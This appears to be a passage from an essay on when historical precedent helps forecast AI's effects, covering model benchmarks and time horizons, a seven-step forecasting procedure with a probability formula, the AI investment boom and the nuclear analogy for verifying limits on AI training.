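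In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A forecast of their performance on these tasks based on that index would have missed most of the difference.

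The finding is a strong reply to people who infer from solved theorems that AI can now do any office job, but it is weaker evidence that AI is far from doing these particular jobs. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once a model masters it, only tasks that no model has mastered will remain.

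An average score is also a poor predictor of when a whole task will be automated. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements and is usable only if it meets all ten, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole piece is usable |
|---|---|
| 65% | About 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve for years with almost no effect on how much work it can take over, and then take over most of it after a small further improvement. The requirements of real tasks aren't independent, and some are much harder to meet than others, so the change could be more gradual. But a manager who assumed AI would keep replacing whole tasks at the past rate could easily underestimate how many it would replace, even if AI's underlying skills improved smoothly.

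### So few forecasts

The table collects the forecasts with a number and a date. Two are reconstructions of what someone would have predicted by extending a pattern.

| Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Judgment, usually starting from base rates | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | Judgment, with knowledge of the field | 8.6% chance of the same | Reached in July 2025 |
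| Reconstruction, early 2026 | Record rate of human mathematicians | 2 leading problems solved in six months | 32 |
| Reconstruction, March 2025 | METR's long-run trend | 7-hour horizon by November 2026 | 27 hours, on harder tasks |
| Cotra, January 2026 | METR's trend, adjusted upwards | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November, on harder tasks |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Latest results and recent pace | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November, on harder tasks |
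| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Detailed causal story | Research on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 | Overall progress about twice as fast by October 2026 |

Most of the misses are too low, which fits the claim that precedent leads people to expect too little change, but the misses are not independent. Five independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all err in the same direction one time in 16. If all five depend on the same few AI models, they will usually err together and provide little more evidence than one forecast. If progress had slowed in 2026, nearly all the same forecasters would have predicted too much.

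The 2022 tournament avoids the bias towards famous misses because its organisers chose the questions in advance and scored all 38, including the dull ones. Neither group scored better overall. But the tournament did not assign people to methods, so its results don't show whether those who reasoned from mechanisms did better than those who reasoned from precedent.

METR's measurements allow a cleaner test over the next year. If the time horizon grows from 27 hours in November 2026 at the long-run rate of doubling every seven months, it will reach about 90 hours by November 2027. At the recent pace, it will reach about 270. Someone who thinks AI is speeding up its own development should expect more than that. Cotra gives a separate reason to expect a longer horizon: very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, so a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to manage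 a project of almost any length. METR will first have to find tasks long enough to tell these forecasts apart.

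## How can one decide whether to rely on the past?

People making decisions about AI often can't wait for METR's next measurements, so they have to judge now how far to rely on comparisons with the past. Advice on doing this existed long before ChatGPT, mostly for officials making decisions about wars and epidemics.

### From lists to causes

In 1986 the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published *Thinking in Time*, a book of methods for officials who use history. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main one. Officials first sort their beliefs about a new situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone proposes an analogy, they list the similarities and differences between the two cases. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May's own version needs only a sheet of paper with a line down the middle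 to separate similarities from differences. Under that version, anyone who can't list at least three of each should consult a historian.

Donato cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a success. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade him against the strike. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but found them less useful. Neustadt and May had not yet written down their methods, so the case can't show that making lists improves decisions.

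An advocate can also fill in the lists of likenesses and differences to suit a conclusion. In 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent President Johnson a memo on whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy. He found many differences and almost no likenesses. France had fought to keep a colony, with half a million troops and little support at home, whereas the United States was backing an independent country and had committed few troops. The New York Review of Books points out that Bundy chose the France of 1954, on the verge of defeat, for his comparison. France in 1950, before its heaviest losses, would have looked more like the United States in 1965. By 1968 the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam and the war was unpopular at home, so two of Bundy's differences had disappeared.

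Bundy's list was accurate, but it left out the process that turns a small war into a large one. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) offer a way to make comparisons more precise by splitting them into three parts. The site is the human activity that a technology affects, the governing logic is the principle by which the technology organises that activity, and the technical mechanism carries out that principle. A book's index and a language model share a site, because people use both to find information. Their logic differs, because an index points to a page that someone wrote, while a model generates an answer from statistical patterns in its training text. A card catalogue and a search engine share a logic, because both point to sources, but they use different mechanisms.

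Qadri and colleagues then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which also depend on people's choices. Wherever people used printing presses, they could make thousands of identical copies. But the presses helped to split the Catholic Church only because reformers translated religious texts and local princes protected the reformers. A forecaster who shows that a new technology has the same mechanism can expect the same structural consequences. To expect the same contingent ones, the forecaster also has to find something that would have the same effect as the princes' protection.

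The line between the two is debatable, as Qadri and colleagues admit. For example, we can't easily trace why a language model gave a particular answer, but that could be because of how such models work or because developers have spent so little on studying them. The framework also doesn't produce a probability, which a forecaster needs.

### Seven steps

The procedure below combines these methods with the argument from mechanisms.

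1. State the exact quantity to forecast, with a date. "Will AI be like electricity?" has no definite answer, but "what share of American working hours will people spend using AI in 2030?" does. The same technology can break one trend and leave a related one alone, as nuclear weapons did with the power and the cost of explosives.

2. Name the mechanism that produced the past pattern. Otherwise nobody can check whether it is still at work. Colvin and Fourie (2026), in *Histories That Matter*, likewise ask people who cite a precedent to say which mechanisms they presume will carry over. If several explanations fit the past, write down all of them, because they may lead to different forecasts.

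3. Ask whether AI changes an input to that mechanism. AI differs from earlier technologies in countless ways, and most have no bearing on any given outcome. Checking the inputs one at a time finds the differences that do. For the speed of adoption, one is that nobody has to replace a factory to use a chatbot.

4. Look for limits that AI leaves in place. If an outcome has to pass through a slow stage, such as a long drug trial, that stage restricts the forecast even if nobody can model the rest.

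5. Check whether the proposed new mechanism is already visible on a small scale. Many false alarms fail here, as cold fusion did when physicists looked for neutrons. A mechanism with a threshold may have little effect until it crosses it, so in that case measure how close it is, as Fermi did with his reactor.

6. See whether different reference classes agree. If they do, the choice between them hardly matters. If they don't, the forecaster needs a causal reason for choosing one. The political scientists George and Bennett describe a method of asking the same questions about every case, which scholars devised partly to discourage officials from relying on a single analogy.

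7. Write down what each view rules out within two years. People can reconcile almost any event with a view that they have left vague. Two years is an arbitrary period, but it is short enough for them to remember what they said and still have time to act.

The Belfer Center's manifesto shows how different reference classes can lead to different forecasts. A Harvard team found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war, which would suggest a 75 percent chance of war between China and the United States. But when one of the manifesto's authors used May's two columns to compare the present with 1914, he concluded that war in the following decade was more likely than he had thought but "still unlikely". The two forecasts cover different periods, which explains some of the gap. Most of the 16 cases also come from before nuclear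 weapons, which made war between major powers far more destructive. Someone who thinks the threat of such destruction prevents wars has a reason to set the 75 percent aside.

The order of the steps matters because people who look at reference classes first tend to pick one that supports what they already believe. By the sixth step they have committed to a mechanism, so others can check whether the classes they choose share it. If AI changes no input to the old mechanism and nobody has proposed a new one, the forecaster can save work by using the base rate and skipping to the last step.

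### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A forecaster who finds a possible new mechanism doesn't have to choose between it and the base rate. Let M mean that the new mechanism operates before the forecast's date. Then

P(outcome) = P(M) × P(outcome given M) + (1 − P(M)) × base rate.

This is the equation for a break with the past from the start of the argument, with the base rate standing in for the chance of the outcome when no new mechanism operates. Suppose that the base rate is 1 percent, that M has a 20 percent chance of operating, and that the outcome has a 50 percent chance if it does. The probability is then

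0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.108,

or 10.8 percent.

| P(M) | Part from the new mechanism | Part from the base rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1.00% | 0.98% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.50% | 0.95% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 10.00% | 0.80% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 25.00% | 0.50% | 25.5% |

The two parts are equal when P(M) is the base rate divided by the sum of the base rate and P(outcome given M), which here is 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. Below that, the base rate contributes more, and the forecaster should look for better historical data. Above it, the forecaster learns more by studying the technology. For instance, when P(M) is 20 percent, doubling the base rate raises the total only from 10.8 to 11.6 percent, while doubling P(M) raises it to 20.6 percent.

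The base rate should come from cases in which no new mechanism was at work, or the forecaster will count novelty twice. If we leave out the jumps that new mechanisms caused, AI Impacts' survey suggests a base rate of about 1 percent for a large jump in a given trend over thirty years, which is the rate used in the example.

M has to mean the same thing in both factors. If M means only that AI helps with AI research, P(M) is 100 percent, because AI already does. But P(outcome given M) must then be much lower than it would be for AI that does nearly all the research. People who use the loose definition for P(M) and the strict one for P(outcome given M) will get a far higher answer than if they had used either definition for both.

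### Where P(M) comes from

Forecasters can easily make up a value for P(M), and the formula then makes their guess look more precise than it is. Breaking M into conditions that other people can check helps. For AI research to accelerate itself, AI would have to do nearly all the work, each improvement would have to add enough research effort to sustain the acceleration, and a shortage of computing power for experiments would have to not prevent the acceleration. If someone gives the first condition a 60 percent chance, the second 50 percent given the first, and the third 50 percent given both, P(M) is 15 percent. Others can dispute the 60 percent by pointing to what AI does at Anthropic, or the last 50 percent by pointing to estimates of how well researchers can substitute for computers.

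Multiplying the probabilities of a list of conditions can also give too low an answer. Ten conditions at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, so a person can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. The conditions often have common causes, in which case meeting one should raise the chance of meeting the next. The list may also leave out another route to the same result.

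A second approach is to start from the record of similar claims and then adjust for evidence. Nobody has properly counted how many announced mechanisms turned out to be real, so the starting figure will be rough, but evidence can change it substantially. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and knows of a sign that has an 80 percent chance of appearing within two years if M is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the odds rise fourfold to 4 to 9, which makes P(M) 31 percent. If it doesn't, they fall to 1 to 36, which makes P(M) 2.7 percent. With the other figures from the table, the probability of the outcome goes from 5.9 percent to about 16 percent in the first case and 2.3 percent in the second. A forecaster who completes the seventh step carefully will already have written down such signs.

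American officials did neither in 1976, after soldiers at Fort Dix caught a flu similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating the whole country. He and his superiors spoke of a strong possibility of a pandemic but refused to give a numerical probability, and President Ford approved the programme. No pandemic came, and officials suspended the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

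Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later studied the decision for the government. In their chapter *Reflections*, they argue that people can compare their judgments more easily when they state them as numbers. If two experts give different figures, they have to ask why and examine each other's reasons. The experts' estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from one in fifty to one in five, but Ford decided without knowing this. The scientists thought that quantifying a hunch was unprofessional and would mislead the public. They had a point that a single figure can mislead, which is a good reason to state a range.

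A range for P(M) is often enough to make a decision. If P(M) is between 2 and 20 percent in the example, the probability of the outcome is between 2 and 10.8 percent. A precaution that is worth taking when the outcome has a 2 percent probability is then worth taking anywhere in that range. If the precaution is worth taking only above 5 percent, the forecaster needs to learn enough about M to tell whether the outcome's probability is above that threshold.

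### The AI investment boom

People compare the money going into AI with the railway boom of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when investors poured money into internet and telecommunications companies. The first step requires narrowing "is AI a bubble?" to a question such as whether the companies and lenders paying for data centres will earn back their money within ten years. That is separate from whether AI will be useful. Croucher (2026) makes the same distinction in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, saying that the technology can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. Telecom companies spent enormous sums on networks in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but people eventually used those networks.

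The mechanism behind these losses is well understood. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 percent interest to build a data centre, which it expects to earn $1.2 billion a year. The interest is only $800 million a year, so the plan looks safe. But rivals build data centres too, and when they all open, prices fall and each earns $600 million a year. The company can't pay its lenders and goes bankrupt, even if demand eventually reaches the level it expected, because the interest is due sooner. Someone who then buys the data centre for $5 billion earns 12 percent a year at once, and 24 percent if that demand arrives.

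AI changes few inputs to this mechanism. Companies still build without knowing what their rivals will build, and better models don't change when their debts fall due. The European Central Bank, whose November review Croucher summarises, warns that a debt-financed boom could end in overbuilding and losses even if AI transforms the economy. Most of the largest American cloud companies now spend more cash than they bring in and are borrowing to cover the difference. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres. Makers of telecom equipment also lent to their customers in the 1990s, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

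One input is different, which is how long the equipment stays useful, and this makes the precedent look too hopeful. Fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 was still useful years later, when demand caught up. A chip bought in 2026 will probably be far behind the newest ones within about five years, so whoever later buys the data centre cheaply will get less useful equipment.

The best candidate for a new mechanism is demand greater than any railway or telephone network ever had, because AI might do a large share of all work. Croucher reports forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030. To earn 10 percent a year on that sum, they would need $550 billion in annual profit. If half the money goes on chips that last five years, they would need another $550 billion a year to replace them. The total of $1.1 trillion is roughly 7 percent of what American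 employers pay their workers, so the companies could earn that much if AI did enough of those workers' jobs. But companies could still build more than even huge demand can support, and competition might pass most of the gains on to customers.

So far, the signs of such demand are mixed. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, but this is mostly money that other companies are spending on AI, so it isn't evidence that the spending is profitable. The European Central Bank found that the cloud companies' earnings had broadly kept up with expectations. In late October, however, Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in a day, the worst in its history, after growth in Google's search advertising slowed. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, attribute this partly to people using Google's own AI answers. A company can therefore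 lose revenue because people use its AI.

Share prices fell widely in November. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 10 percent in one week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compares how far seven technology companies fell from their peaks in 2000 and in 2026. Intel fell 60 percent in 2000 and 64 percent in 2026, while Cisco fell 52 percent and then 30 percent. The seven companies' average falls were almost the same, at 52 and 51 percent. But Mackintosh chose companies that survived the dotcom crash, so his comparison leaves out those whose shares became worthless. He also notes that the earlier crash led to a recession, which had not happened this time.

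These falls are weaker support for the precedent than they look. Investors know what happened to the dotcom companies, so some of them may be selling because of the analogy. Interest rates were also rising, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a personal scandal, though the board soon reinstated him. The falls reflect investors' expectations of what data centres will earn, and those expectations could be wrong.

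Different reference classes agree that technology shares' lead over the market peaks and then shrinks, but they disagree about when. A Deutsche Bank study of 19 technological revolutions, summarised in CFi.CN's *200年股市研究警示* (2026), picks out seven involving information technology. In the median case, shares did best relative to the market about 5.4 years after the technology went on sale, and about half of the extra return had gone by the tenth year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the peak would come in spring 2028. Mackintosh's comparison suggests that it may already have passed. Investors can't use the 2028 date to decide when to sell, because it is based on the median of only seven cases, about half of which peaked earlier and half later.

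Suppose that builders lost money in 80 percent of comparable booms. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that demand will be large enough to change the pattern, and that builders would still have a 40 percent chance of losing money in that case. The formula then gives a 72 percent chance of a loss (0.08 + 0.64). The 80 percent is only an illustration, and a real count might be too high because people forget booms that ended quietly. But the result would stay close to the base rate for any modest P(M), so history is a good guide here.

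If the precedent holds, at least one large builder should default, or sell data centres at a heavy loss, by the end of 2028, while people use AI more than ever. Most of the big cloud companies should again be bringing in more cash than they spend by then, without having cut their investment, if demand outruns construction instead. Croucher recommends watching their spending plans, cash and the extra interest that lenders charge them, which they or their lenders report regularly.

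### Inspecting AI as if it were uranium

Governments have limited nuclear weapons partly by sending inspectors to count materials, and many people propose doing something similar for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One specific question to forecast is whether inspectors could discover that a country was secretly training an AI model with more computing power than a treaty allowed before the training finished.

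Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both materials give off radiation, and a country can make them only in reactors and large plants. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. They can add up what a plant has produced and received, subtract what it has shipped, and compare the result with what they find, so 8 kilograms taken from the plant would show up as a shortfall.

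Two important ingredients of AI are chips and trained models. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, whereas a trained model is a file of weights (the numbers that developers adjust during training) that anyone with access can copy.

| | Bomb material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a country gets more | Builds reactors or enrichment plants | Buys from a few makers, or builds very advanced factories | Copies a file |
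| What inspectors can look for | Radiation, chemical traces, large plants | Sales records, serial numbers, heavy use of electricity | Very little |
| What a theft leaves behind | A shortage | A shortage | The original file, intact |

The nuclear precedent therefore supports counting chips much more strongly than it supports controlling finished models. Hatz reports two limits to the comparison. Inspectors would find hidden chips harder to detect than uranium because chips aren't radioactive, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Model weights have already been copied on a small scale. In 2023 someone posted Meta's language model LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers, and nobody could recall the copies.

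Biological weapons are a better precedent for AI model weights than nuclear weapons are, because living organisms can also multiply. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and it secretly ran a huge programme for about two decades. The case shows how long a government can hide something that needs little material, but it doesn't show that inspection would have failed, because the treaty had no inspectors. The nuclear and biological precedents support different conclusions about whether inspection of AI would work because each resembles a different part of AI.

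Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks governments could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. This is plausible because training with few chips is slow. If a treaty banned any training run that would occupy 100,000 chips for three months, a country that hid 5,000 chips would need 60 months to do the same training, so inspectors who missed the chips at first would still have years to find them.

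But the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays about the same, while the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing, and the hidden chips could do it in less than seven months. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller numbers of chips, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary businesses. So even for chips, AI changes an important input to the old mechanism.

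Some lessons about diplomacy carry over better than the lessons about inspection. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments distrust a rival that is ahead of them whatever the technology is, so a country behind in AI will probably see a similar proposal the same way. A treaty may be even harder to agree on now, because no event has convinced governments that AI is dangerous the way Hiroshima convinced them that nuclear weapons were.

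Hatz argues that a comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against mistakes and make bold proposals respectable even when the two cases aren't closely similar, and that critics of the nuclear analogy miss these uses. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help with forecasting, since a respectable proposal can still fail.

Governments could cheaply test within two years whether nuclear inspection is a reasonable analogy for inspecting AI chips. One team could hide several thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building, and another could try to find them using sales records, electricity data and a limited number of visits. The analogy would be reasonable if the searchers usually succeeded, but no government should sign a treaty that relies on it if they usually failed.

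### When nobody knows the mechanism

The main objection to this procedure is that it requires knowledge people lack. They turn to history because they don't understand how AI will affect the world, but they can't complete the second and third steps without explaining those effects. This resembles the extrapolator's circle, in which checking whether a precedent applies already requires knowing the answer.

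The objection is partly right, but the steps often require much less than a full theory of AI. Nobody has to understand intelligence to know that computer files are easy to copy or that loans fall due. The ease of copying files was enough to show that inspectors can't count a model's weights as they count plutonium. Employment is harder to forecast because it depends mainly on whether AI will take over new kinds of work as quickly as they appear, which nobody knows yet. In such cases, a forecaster should give a wide range for P(M) and say which fact would narrow it, because a precise forecast based on two centuries of automation would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

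People can also reduce how much they need to know by separating decisions that have different deadlines. In 1976 drug companies had to order eggs and start making vaccine quickly, but nobody had to decide so soon whether to vaccinate the whole population. Sencer presented the two as a single decision. Neustadt and Fineberg think the country could have made the vaccine, prepared to use it, and waited for a definite trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Similarly, governments could start recording who owns advanced chips before deciding whether to limit training, because those records would be very hard to reconstruct later.

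A harder problem is that people may carry out the steps badly. Bundy wrote a careful memo for a conclusion he already favoured, and he could have done the same while following seven steps and using a formula. Neustadt and Fineberg warn that expert panels drift towards agreement and overstate their conclusions, so they recommend that scientists from outside the field check the logic. Officials may also ignore the work. Colvin and Fourie report that the British Treasury had a historical section from 1965, but that many Treasury officials treated its papers as an unwelcome burden.

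Nobody has tested whether this procedure improves forecasts. Neustadt and May supported their methods with case studies they chose themselves, which are open to the same doubts as any list of famous successes and failures. A fair test would randomly assign forecasters to follow the steps or work as usual, give both groups the same questions about AI, and score their forecasts two years later. The steps take time, so a small improvement might not be worth the time for minor questions.

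Sometimes the mechanism depends on something that nobody has discovered, and no procedure can reveal it. In that case, the most useful thing to write down is what evidence would make us change course. Russell Alexander, an adviser on the swine flu programme, asked Sencer this question in 1976. Anyone who had answered it for Szilard's chain reaction in 1934 would have known what the uranium results of 1939 meant, six years before the first atomic bomb.
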